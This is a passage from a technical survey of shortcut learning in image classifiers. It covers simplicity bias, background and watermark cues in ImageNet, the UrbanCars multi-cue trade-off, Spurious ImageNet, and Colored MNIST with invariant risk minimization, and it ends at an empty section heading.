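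To explain why networks prefer some cues to others, Scimeca and colleagues trained ResNet20s of various sizes on one cue at a time and recorded how many parameters were needed to get training error below 1%. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even the largest network, with 273,000 parameters, did not get below 1%. This ranking matches the order of preference. They connect it with a theoretical bound, under which a network with random parameters is exponentially less likely to compute a more complex function. Networks that use colour should therefore fill much more of the parameter space than networks that use orientation, and training should find them first.

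They tested this by taking a network that used one cue, disturbing its parameters and training it again on the data where all cues agreed. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while networks that used another cue drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew. Shape withstood larger disturbances than size, the reverse of their order in the main experiment, so the results match only approximately. The bound also applies to randomly chosen parameters, and training does not choose parameters at random. Predicting which cue ResNet20 prefers from the number of parameters ResNet20 needs for it also comes close to restating that the network learns what is easy for it to learn. This objection applies less to the preference for colour, which very different networks share.

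Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that the word "easy" tends to run together. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In their artificial data, a core feature and a shortcut each take a value z, whose sign indicates the label with a chosen reliability. The input combines them as

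x = a_s z_s u_s + a_c z_c u_c,

where u_s and u_c are random directions and the amplification a determines how strongly each feature shows up in the input. They could therefore make the shortcut less reliable than the core feature and more prominent at the same time.

Since both features are imperfect, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on it than the statistically best classifier did. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was amplified more. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was right less often than the other feature. The excess reliance increased with depth and was greater in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

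In images, a feature can be made more available by enlarging the object that carries it. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the core feature and the shortcut, and varied their sizes. A ResNet-18, another convolutional network, tended to rely on the larger object. When the shortcut was four times as available as the core feature, the network favoured it even when it was less reliable. Backgrounds may be highly available for the same reason, since they usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. Li and colleagues report a similar preference for colour in handwritten digits whose colour matches the label 90% of the time. Networks first learn the features that vary most across the data, and colour accounts for most of the variation in these images.

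Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for the trade-off in very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. The network is biased towards the more amplified feature whenever that feature also has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class average from zero, which increases with predictivity. A feature that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, so under this rule the network favours the less reliable feature once it is about 1.24 times as amplified as the other. This figure is only a rough guide, because the derivation replaces the network with a polynomial approximation. The two features' effects first differ in the ninth derivative of the measure of reliance, which shows the direction of the bias but very little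 about its size.

The matching theorem, that linear networks have no such bias, is narrower than it sounds. In this analysis, a linear network's predictor has a single component. The theorem's change in amplification can only multiply that component by a constant, which the measure ignores. But the component weights each feature's value by a²μ, so a strongly amplified cue dominates it, much as the cue at ±6 dominated the most robust linear detector in the previous section. The paper's trained linear models showed little bias, probably because the classes overlapped. When classes overlap, there is one best linear boundary, and the classifier can compensate for any amplification by rescaling its weights.

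### When the cue is sometimes wrong

When one cue predicts every training label, a network can minimise the training loss without learning any other cue. Real cues usually have exceptions, but simplicity bias can persist despite them. Shah and colleagues replaced the linear feature with a noisy one that was uninformative for 10% of examples, which limits a classifier that uses it alone to 95% accuracy. The other 49 features were seven-slab features that predicted the label perfectly. Without the noisy feature, the same networks learned the slabs and reached about 100% accuracy. With it, they reached between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Randomising the slabs did not change this accuracy, while randomising the noisy feature reduced it to 50%. These were the best results from 180 combinations of training settings for each of six networks.

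Accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had mostly memorised the examples that the linear feature could not classify, even though any one of the 49 slab features would have classified them all correctly. Shah and colleagues also averaged up to ten independently trained networks on a noisier version of the data, where the linear feature supported only 75% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 75% because all the networks had learned the same feature and made the same mistakes.

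LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse exceptions mathematically. Each example has d inputs, each either +1 or −1. The true rule is exclusive or (XOR): the label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match, so neither input predicts the label on its own. The third input is a spurious cue that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining d − 3 inputs are random. The network again has one hidden layer of ReLU units, but training now adjusts both layers and uses new examples in each batch.

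If λ is much smaller than 1/log d, then for large d the network is almost always right on examples that fit the cue and almost always wrong on the exceptions. This happens after enough training steps to learn XOR if the cue were absent. In one of the theorem's two cases, the network has also trained on about as many examples as it would need to do so.

At first the network's weights on the cue and on the XOR rule both grow exponentially, at similar rates. But because the cue is linear, it also gets a constant extra push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d, and it soon determines nearly every output. This slows learning of the XOR rule, because the loss weights each example by 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ is the score multiplied by the label. As the network's weight on the cue grows, γ rises for all the examples that fit the cue. Their weight in the loss shrinks roughly as e^(−γ), so the network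 learns less about XOR from them. Examples that don't fit the cue keep nearly their full weight, but are too rare to contribute much.

The condition on λ decides whether this lasts. Examples that fit the cue push its weight up with a combined force of (1 − λ)/(1 + e^γ), and the exceptions push it down with λ/(1 + e^(−γ)). The forces balance at

γ = log((1 − λ)/λ),

which is about 2.9 when 5% of examples are exceptions, as in Waterbirds, and about 4.6 when 1% are. The theorem requires exceptions so rare that training ends before the balance point. A fixed share of exceptions falls outside it, however small that share is, because 1/log d goes to zero as d grows.

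LaBonte and Muthukumar offer what they call preliminary evidence that the network can eventually learn XOR, the true rule, when the share of exceptions, λ, is fixed. In an idealised calculation for a single hidden unit, the weight on XOR grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ) once the cue has reached its balance point. The rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the network needs more than four times as long with 1%. In their simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, several hidden units switched to XOR partway through training while others continued to use the cue. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes much the same mechanism for capable models in general. Once the network has little left to learn from the shortcut, the exceptions have more relative influence, which can be enough to overcome simplicity bias.

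How soon a network leaves the cue may also depend on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a classifier as a way of compressing the labels. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to describe, plus some bits for every label that it fails to predict with certainty. With N examples,

total cost = length of the rule + N × extra bits per label.

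Suppose a colour rule is right 90% of the time, so correcting its errors takes 0.47 bits per label, and a perfect digit rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure). The digit rule then gives the shorter total description after about 4,300 examples. If colour is right 99% of the time, this takes about 25,000 examples, and if colour is always right it never happens. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on coloured digits changed features in the way the theory predicts. More data can also favour a spurious cue. The same researchers gave each digit a watermark that was highly predictive but complicated to decode, and the theory implies that with enough data a learner will switch from the digit to the watermark.

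The noisy slab data do not fit this account well. The linear feature leaves about 4,000 bits unexplained over 40,000 training examples. A hand-written rule for one seven-slab feature needs a direction and six thresholds, while the linear rule needs a direction and one threshold. The five extra thresholds take far fewer than 4,000 bits to specify, so an ideal compressor would have switched to the slab feature, but the networks did not. Marty and colleagues can allow for this because they measure the length of a rule relative to the learner, so a rule that is hard to find by gradient descent counts as long. The choice of cue then depends on how hard each rule is to learn, which may have little to do with how short it is when written out.

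Almost all of this evidence comes from datasets that researchers constructed. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a feature. Without one, earlier demonstrations were limited to data where features are easy to define. They give a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

The same bias appears in Waterbirds, whose images are closer to ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much further than a statistically ideal classifier's would have. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour, which suggests that the background is so available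 partly because of its size and colour.

However, networks ignore the harder feature less completely in these pictures than in the slab data. Kirichenko and colleagues' network still made some use of the bird even after they removed every exception from its training set.

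## Removing, swapping or adding the cue in images

Most of the experiments so far used data that researchers had built around a known cue. ImageNet wasn't built that way, but its photographs still contain many cues. To test whether a network relies on one, researchers edit the picture without changing the object itself. They move the object to another background, or add or delete a mark. Every such edit changes more than the cue. Cutting out a bird leaves a ragged outline, and a bird pasted into a kitchen looks odd regardless of what the network has learned about kitchens. A fall in accuracy is good evidence that the network relies on the cue only if some comparison accounts for the edit's other effects.

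### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made a set of edited photographs called ImageNet-9. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test pictures in each, and changed the objects and backgrounds in seven ways. For most of these edits, a segmentation program traced the object's outline, and people removed the worst cut-outs from the test set. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained on unedited photographs of the nine classes. Guessing would give 11%.

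| Variant | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a picture of the same class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a picture of the next class in a fixed order | 71.2% |
| No-FG | Black, in the object's outline | Unchanged | 55.8% |
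| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with strips of background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0% |

The Background Gap is the difference between two of these figures:

Background Gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

This network's accuracy differs by 14.3 points between the two sets. Both sets contain pasted objects with the same rough edges, so the edges cannot explain the difference. A comparison with the original photographs would have given a difference of 20.7 points, but the network loses 6.4 of those points even when the new background suits the object.

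The control matters much more for a ResNet-50 trained on all thousand ImageNet classes. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% on the originals to 82.3% on matching backgrounds, and then to 76.3% on random ones. The first drop, 13.9 points, comes from the pasting and the loss of the picture's own background, and the second, 6.0 points, is the Background Gap. Without the Mixed-Same control, the effect of a wrong background would have looked about three times as large.

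A fish from one pond probably still fits into another pond better than onto a lawn, in lighting and scale as well as in subject, and a network might do badly on odd scenes in general. But the objects themselves stay recognisable, since a network that Xiao and colleagues trained on Mixed-Rand pictures scored 71.3% with matching backgrounds and 71.5% with random ones. A network with the same amount of ordinary training data scored 73.8% and 53.6%. On unedited photographs, however, the network trained on Mixed-Rand scored only 73.2%, compared with 86.0% after ordinary training.

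The table also shows the effects of missing and misleading backgrounds separately. Replacing a matching background with black lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, and replacing the black with a random background lowered it by another 8.5. As with Waterbirds, the misleading background reduced accuracy more than the missing one, though the network may not have treated black as neutral.

When an experimenter removes the object instead of the background, the outline of the hole can still help the network identify the object. The network was right 55.8% of the time when a black shape matching its outline replaced the object, but only 34.0% when a black rectangle did. Even a rectangle reveals something about the object's size. A network trained only on cut-out objects named about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, twice the rate of guessing.

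Xiao and colleagues also estimate that ordinary classifiers need the background to classify 35% of the pictures correctly. They counted the pictures that a network labelled correctly in the original and incorrectly in the Mixed-Rand version. This estimate is probably too high, because the Mixed-Rand version adds a conflicting background as well as removing the right one, and the network also lost about 12 points of accuracy on objects pasted onto matching backgrounds.

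### Choosing the worst background

An experimenter can also try many backgrounds on the same object and keep the most harmful one. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This figure counts only errors towards that class, so it excludes mistakes caused by the oddness of the picture unless they happen to produce the same label.

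The 87.5% is the share of objects for which a search found at least one background that fooled the network, not how often a change of background fools it. On randomly chosen backgrounds, the network in the table was wrong about a quarter of the time. A search can succeed on most objects even when each attempt rarely does. If one background in a hundred flipped the prediction for a given picture, trying 200 at random would succeed 87% of the time. The backgrounds differed greatly in strength. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, and about two thirds of all non-insect objects had at least one insect background that worked, but most insect backgrounds fooled the network far less often.

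This experiment lies between a cue edit and an adversarial perturbation. A person can describe each change ("put the dog on this leaf"), but the change is found by searching through backgrounds, and the result depends on how many are searched.

### Accuracy and reliance on the background

Xiao and colleagues compared ten networks, and the more accurate ones generally had smaller Background Gaps. Among the five trained on the nine classes, the gap was 22.0 points for the least accurate network and 13.0 for the most accurate. Among the five trained on all of ImageNet, it was 13.6 for the least accurate and 7.8 for the most accurate, but a network of intermediate accuracy had the smallest gap, 6.0.

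More accurate networks were also better at naming the class from the background alone, so they still extracted information from backgrounds. But their ability to recognise objects had improved more, so a wrong background outweighed the object less often. In the earlier bird example, the mallard's contribution to the score had grown more than the lake's.

Networks trained on all of ImageNet also had smaller gaps than those trained on nine classes, and Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why. Splitting the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. More training images made no noticeable difference, and adversarial training did not help.

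Later measurements include clear exceptions to the trend. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of the same vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With ordinary ImageNet training, it was 81.1% accurate and had a Background Gap of 5.4 points. A version pre-trained on 3.6 billion other images, with only its last layer fitted to ImageNet, was slightly more accurate at 81.9%, but its gap was 10.4 points. Fitting the whole network to ImageNet reduced the gap to 4.4 points and raised accuracy to 85.3%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to any single model's reliance on backgrounds.

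### Adding a watermark

Many ImageNet training pictures in the class "carton" (cardboard boxes) have a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or one of its employees. The carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers use to test their networks, have no such watermark. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 48% of these carton pictures, compared with 76% of all validation pictures.

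Li, Evtimov and colleagues made the ImageNet-W test set by laying a transparent watermark over every validation picture. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", which does not match the text on the training pictures, and the object remains visible underneath. They tested 19 models.

| Model | Change in accuracy, all classes | Change in average probability of "carton" | Change in accuracy on cartons |
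|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary training | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
| CLIP, large vision transformer | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
| Average of all 19 | −10.7 | +1.74 | +26.7 |

All changes are in percentage points. CLIP learns from pictures paired with captions, and here it classified images without training on ImageNet labels.

The last column is the best evidence that the watermark acts as a cue. An edit that only damaged the pictures would lower accuracy on cartons too, but accuracy on cartons rose in every model. However, these figures come from few pictures. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so CLIP's 12-point rise corresponds to six carton pictures and the ResNet-50's 40-point rise to twenty.

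The overall fall in accuracy is harder to attribute to this one link. For the ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose by less than eight points while accuracy fell by almost 27, so the model must have given other labels to most of the images it newly got wrong. Some of those labels may also be linked to watermarks. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that Chinese watermarks affect many ImageNet classes besides "carton", in all the popular networks it studied.

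The watermark is unlikely to lower accuracy mainly by hiding the objects. In another experiment from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 and retrained only its last layer, adding watermarks to random training pictures. After retraining, the watermark lowered accuracy by 5.8 points instead of 25.4. The frozen layers must therefore still have been extracting enough information about the objects under the watermark, and the original last layer was using it badly.

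CLIP's inclusion shows that the problem extends beyond networks trained on ImageNet. Some versions of CLIP were trained on LAION, a collection of up to two billion captioned web images, and the researchers found watermarked cartons there too. A larger dataset also taken from the web can easily contain the same correlation.

The watermark is still used as a test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering a network's internal representations, applies it to ten classes and three recent image models. But the benchmark gives each class its own watermark during additional training, to make the classifiers more sensitive to it. Any reliance it measures is therefore partly a result of that training, and is little guide to how much the models relied on watermarks beforehand.

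### Marks in medical images

Medical images also contain marks from equipment and hospitals, such as the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays described earlier. Li, Evtimov and colleagues cite work on models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays and performed much worse after cues such as hospital tags were removed. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have also reported spurious features in skin-lesion classifiers.

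Removing a mark and adding one test for different medical errors. Suppose that, in a collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appear beside some harmless moles but never beside cancers. Deleting a patch may change the classifier's answer from "harmless" to "malignant", a false alarm. Adding a patch beside a cancer may change the answer from "malignant" to "harmless", leaving the patient untreated. Adding patches to photographs of harmless moles that lack them helps show whether the patch acts as a cue or merely hides useful skin. If it merely hides skin, accuracy would probably fall on both kinds of photograph. If it acts as a cue for "harmless", accuracy will fall on the cancers and rise on the moles, as it did on the watermarked cartons.

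Deleting a hospital tag may reverse the cue instead of removing it, as with the photographer's signature in the bird example. Filling in the corner where the tag was can also leave traces that real scans don't have.

### Two cues in one picture

Real photographs usually contain several cues. To study this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which each picture shows a car in the centre, a background, and another object to the right. The task is to tell city cars such as sedans from country cars such as trucks. City backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest roads. City objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects include cows and horses.

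The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of pictures and neither does in 0.25%. The test set contains every combination equally often, which lets the experimenters compare accuracy when only the background, only the object, or both don't match the car. All the pictures are pasted together in the same way, so the pasting should affect every group about equally.

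The table compares ordinary ResNet-50 training with DI, a method that uses cue labels to reduce reliance on the cues. The last three columns give the percentage-point change from the accuracy in the second column.

| Training | Accuracy on the training mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| DI, background labels | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
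| DI, object labels | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| DI, both sets of labels | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

With ordinary training, two misleading cues together do far more harm than the sum of their separate effects. This can happen even if the network just adds up the evidence, with no complicated interaction between the cues. In an invented example, the car contributes 2 to the score, the background 1.5 and the object 2.5, and a positive score gives the correct answer. If only the background misleads, the score is 2 − 1.5 + 2.5 = 3, and if only the object misleads, it is 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, so both answers are still correct. If both mislead, the score is 2 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −2 and the answer is wrong.

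Labels for one cue made the other more harmful. Li, Evtimov and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole problem because reducing reliance on one cue amplifies reliance on another. The invented numbers show a second way to read the result. If training removes the background's contribution, a misleading object leaves a score of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the answer is now wrong. The object contributes as much as before, but the background no longer supports the correct answer.

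Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, turns this explanation into a theorem about linear classifiers. Each cue has a strength s, and so does the core feature. For a group of pictures, the classifier is right when the margin

M = s(core) + sum of s over helpful cues − sum of s over misleading cues

is positive, where the sums include only the cues that the classifier still uses. If training now eliminates a helpful cue of strength s, the group changes from right to wrong exactly when 0 < M ≤ s. The margin of the worst group, in which all the cues mislead, can only rise.

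The UrbanCars figures are consistent with this account. After DI training with background labels, accuracy falls by nearly the same amount whether the object misleads alone or together with the background, so the network has mostly stopped using the background. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested four methods that use labels for a single cue. With each method, the unlabelled cue became more harmful by itself, but accuracy improved when both cues misled.

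Alavi also tested it on bird photographs with two cues, the background and a watermark. A network that had learned to ignore the background fell from 97.3% to 93.5% accuracy when only the watermark was misleading. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and ignoring both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The paper is a preprint, and Alavi says AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so independent replication would be welcome.

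The evidence in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that some methods amplify a cue is much weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars, where some of the changes exceed 20 points. On ImageNet, the paper counts a method as amplifying the watermark cue if the watermark raises accuracy on cartons by 32 points instead of 30, a difference of one picture out of 50. Augmentation with altered textures raised the figure to 36 points, a difference of three pictures.

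Counting how often the output flips is also a poor way to find cues when there are several. Alavi added eight cues, each able to predict the label, to pictures of cats and dogs. Changing any one of them rarely flipped the output because the other seven still supported the original label. A test that counted flips detected no cue at all in three of five training runs, while a test that measured changes in the score detected all eight. A classifier may therefore rely entirely on cues even if its output stays the same when one is removed.

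### When software makes the edit

Cutting and pasting gives exact control over the cue in data sets assembled from separate parts. For ordinary photographs, researchers increasingly ask a generative model to make the change ("replace the forest with a lake") and another model to check the result. Such edits can distort a flip test in two ways. If the edit alters the object, a flip can look like reliance on the cue. If the edit leaves the cue in place, the classifier can look more robust than it is.

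Alavi measured whether generated edits to bird and car pictures damaged the object and whether they changed the background to the other type. The edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases. Of the edits that the checking model, CLIP, accepted, only 14% to 43% had changed the background to the other type. Another system, trained to find edits that fool the classifier, painted over the object, but CLIP still accepted 79% to 92% of those edits.

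Even a well-made edit should be compared with a placebo edit, which replaces something with another thing of the same type, such as one lake with another. Alavi looked for cues by measuring how far an edit moved the score, first using simple pixel changes as the baseline. This wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, partly because the test used pictures on which the network had been unusually confident or unusually unsure, and almost any large edit moves such extreme scores. Using placebo edits as the baseline eliminated the false confirmations. Mixed-Same rests on the same principle, that a wrong background should be compared with another newly pasted background, never with an untouched photograph.

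### Photographs that nobody edited

Another way to avoid artefacts is to use real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. Neuhaus and colleagues searched for such photographs for 100 cues in ImageNet. One cue is the bird feeder, which appears, whole or in part, in about 30% of the hummingbird training pictures. Networks labelled photographs of empty feeders "hummingbird", and did the same when bees were sitting on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

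To find the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues analysed the last stage of a network. The score for class k is a sum over features, and they regrouped this sum into components that vary independently across the training pictures of that class:

fₖ(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant.

One component of the hummingbird score responds mainly to feeders. For each of the ten most promising components per class, the researchers generated a picture that strongly activated it and looked at the training photographs where it was strongest. A person then marked the components that showed something other than the object, which took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

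Neuhaus and colleagues then assembled Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Two people confirmed that each photograph showed the cue and not the object. A classifier's score is the chance that it gives a higher class probability to a random photograph of the class's object, such as a hummingbird, than to a random photograph of the cue alone. A classifier that ignores the cue should score close to 1. The network they used for the search scored 0.630. The best of the listed models trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 0.882, and models with additional pre-training reached about 0.92.

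Part of that improvement comes about because the larger collection, ImageNet-21k, has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has a reason to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. One vision transformer scored 0.850 with ordinary ImageNet training and 0.917 after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. The classes "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained a problem.

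These photographs have no pasted edges, but Spurious ImageNet kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already mislabelled it. It therefore shows that a feeder can make many networks predict "hummingbird", but not how often feeders do so in general. Because it compares different photographs, it also contains no flips in the strict sense.

The same analysis leads to a repair, SpuFix, which needs no retraining. It subtracts the spurious components from the score whenever they are positive:

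repaired fₖ(x) = fₖ(x) − sum of max(αₗ(x), 0) over the spurious components l.

With SpuFix, a feeder adds nothing to the hummingbird score, while the bird's own components still contribute to it. For the network used in the search, the result improved from 0.630 to 0.763, and ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. To apply SpuFix to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in its features that varies most closely with each spurious component. The gains were much smaller there. The best model trained on ordinary ImageNet improved from 0.882 to 0.907, and most of the pre-trained models improved by less than 0.01. The large improvement on the first network also somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers had ranked the candidate photographs by the same components that SpuFix removes. SpuFix can only remove cues that someone has already found.

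Unedited photographs can also show what happens when the cue is missing. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) ranked ImageNet photographs by how strongly they contained the spurious cues for their class, so that otters in water came near the top and otters on land near the bottom. For each of 357 classes, they compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photographs. All 89 models were less accurate on the lowest-ranked ones, by 10 to 30 points. Editing artefacts cannot explain the drop, but an otter on land may also differ from one in water in pose, size or distance.

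The reverse also happened in 15.7% of the classes. Models were 54 points less accurate on car wheels when the rest of the car was strongly visible, probably because a car body is better evidence for one of the car classes. Some of these errors are faults in the labels. In the five most extreme classes, 80% of the pictures with strong cues contained several labelled objects, compared with 8% of those with weak cues. If a network answers "car" for a picture of a whole car labelled "car wheel", its answer reveals little about spurious cues.

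### Multimodal models

Researchers have mostly used this second kind of test on newer models that answer questions about pictures. Besides the comparison of sorted photographs described earlier, Hosseini and colleagues ran a deletion experiment on three of their models. They removed the parts of the image that showed the object before the model processed them, then asked the model whether the object was there.

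After deletion, Qwen2-VL, a model from 2024, falsely detected the object in 35.3% of images with the strongest cue and 15.1% of images without that cue. In natural photographs that lacked the object, the rates were 13.5% with the cue and 1.8% without it, so deletion raised false detections by 13 points even when the cue was absent. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the high rates to the unfamiliarity of such images, but the shape of the gap may also have helped the model guess the object, as the black outlines in ImageNet-9 did. The 20-point difference between the two deletion rates is better evidence of the cue's effect, because both sets of images had been altered in the same way. The other two models, Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-1.6, gave similar results.

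Warning a model about cues did not solve the problem. Telling the models to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised the rate of false detections in pictures with the cue from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL, and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Naming the strongest cue in the question roughly halved Qwen2-VL's false detections, but the model also missed more objects that appeared without the cue, and its recognition gap grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points.

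At least some of the reliance arises before the model produces any words. Hosseini and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the output of the part of the model that processes images. These classifiers' accuracy also fell by about 6 points on average when cues were missing, about the same as Qwen2-VL's own recognition gap on those photographs. The newest model in the study, Qwen3.5, was not part of the deletion or prompting experiments. It is also fairly small, with nine billion parameters, so the results do not show how the largest current models behave.

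## Recolouring, rotating and moving the cue

An experimenter can also leave the cue in the picture and change its colour, position or angle. These edits test whether a classifier uses the cue and how precisely it has learned it. Some edits also change how the object looks, so even a classifier that relies on the object may change its prediction.

### Red and green digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a data set called Colored MNIST from the handwritten digits of MNIST. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They produced each example in three steps:

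1. They gave the picture the label 0 for a digit from 0 to 4, and the label 1 for a digit from 5 to 9.
2. They reversed this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which counts as the right answer in training and testing.
3. They coloured the digit red if the final label was 1 and green if it was 0, with exceptions. The exceptions made up 20% of one training set, 10% of the other and 90% of the test set.

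Because of the noise added in the second step, a perfect digit reader is right only 75% of the time. The colour follows the final label, noise included, so it is right for 80% of one training set and 90% of the other. If the two sets are equally large, as *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes them, colour is right 85% of the time in training. In the test set it is right only 10% of the time. The shares of the four possible combinations follow from these figures:

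| Colour fits the label | Digit fits the label | Share in training | Share in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Yes | No | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| No | Yes | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| No | No | 3.75% | 22.5% |

When colour and digit disagree in training, colour is right almost twice as often, so the most accurate rule for the training data is to answer by colour every time. An ideal classifier would score an image by adding log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for the colour and log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 for the digit, each positive or negative depending on the label it indicates. A red 7 scores 2.83 and a green 7 scores −0.64, so recolouring alone flips the output, although a 7 without any colour would still score 1.10.

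Colored MNIST is therefore a poor test of simplicity bias. Even a learner with no preference for simple features would rely on colour, because that is the best way to predict the training labels. In the slab experiments, by contrast, networks neglected features that would have made them more accurate.

The table compares the networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with two calculated limits.

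| Classifier | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the colour rule reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Perfect digit reader (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

No rule could correctly classify more than 85% of new pictures from the training mix, so the first network had probably memorised some of its noisy examples. With the colours reversed, it scored 17.1%. A classifier that read digits perfectly would get the same score if, when digit and colour disagreed, it followed the digit in only about one in nine pictures and the colour in the rest.

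The grey network is a control with the same digits and the same label noise. Its accuracy hardly changes between training and test, so the test digits are no harder than the training digits, and the 70-point fall in the first network's accuracy must come from the colour. But the grey network is almost 14 points less accurate on the training mix, so anyone who chose between the two by their accuracy on such data would pick the network that fails on the test set.

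Invariant risk minimization, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, tries to find the stable feature without being told which one it is. It uses the fact that the colour rule is more reliable in one training set than in the other. A classifier that answers by colour should give a red digit a score of log 4 ≈ 1.39 in the first set and log 9 ≈ 2.20 in the second, and no single score is right for both. A classifier that answers by digit should use log 3 ≈ 1.10 in both. The method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever rescaling the scores would improve the fit in one of the sets:

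total loss = sum over the sets of [loss + λ × (slope of the loss with respect to the scale of the scores)²],

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The resulting network lost only 4 points when the colour rule reversed. Later tests were less favourable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that this practical version of the method can fail, most visibly when colour was the stable feature and the digit the unstable one. In another coloured version of MNIST, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) found the method no better than ordinary training, while a network that saw only grey digits worked perfectly. Deleting the colour is more reliable, but someone has to know that colour is the cue.

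The effect of recolouring whole photographs is harder to interpret. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) replaced every colour with its opposite and tested nine openly available multimodal models. Accuracy fell by 10.1 points on MMBench, a set of questions about what pictures show, and by 1.4 points on MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic subjects. They conclude that perception depends on absolute colours and reasoning does not. However, the models made much less use of the pictures on MMMU-Pro. Removing the pictures lowered accuracy by about 47 points on MMBench and 12 on MMMU-Pro, so inverting the colours destroyed about 22% of the pictures' contribution on MMBench and 12% on MMMU-Pro. The loss on MMBench also need not come from spurious cues, because if a question asks for the colour of a car, inverting the picture changes the right answer.

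### A pattern in the corner

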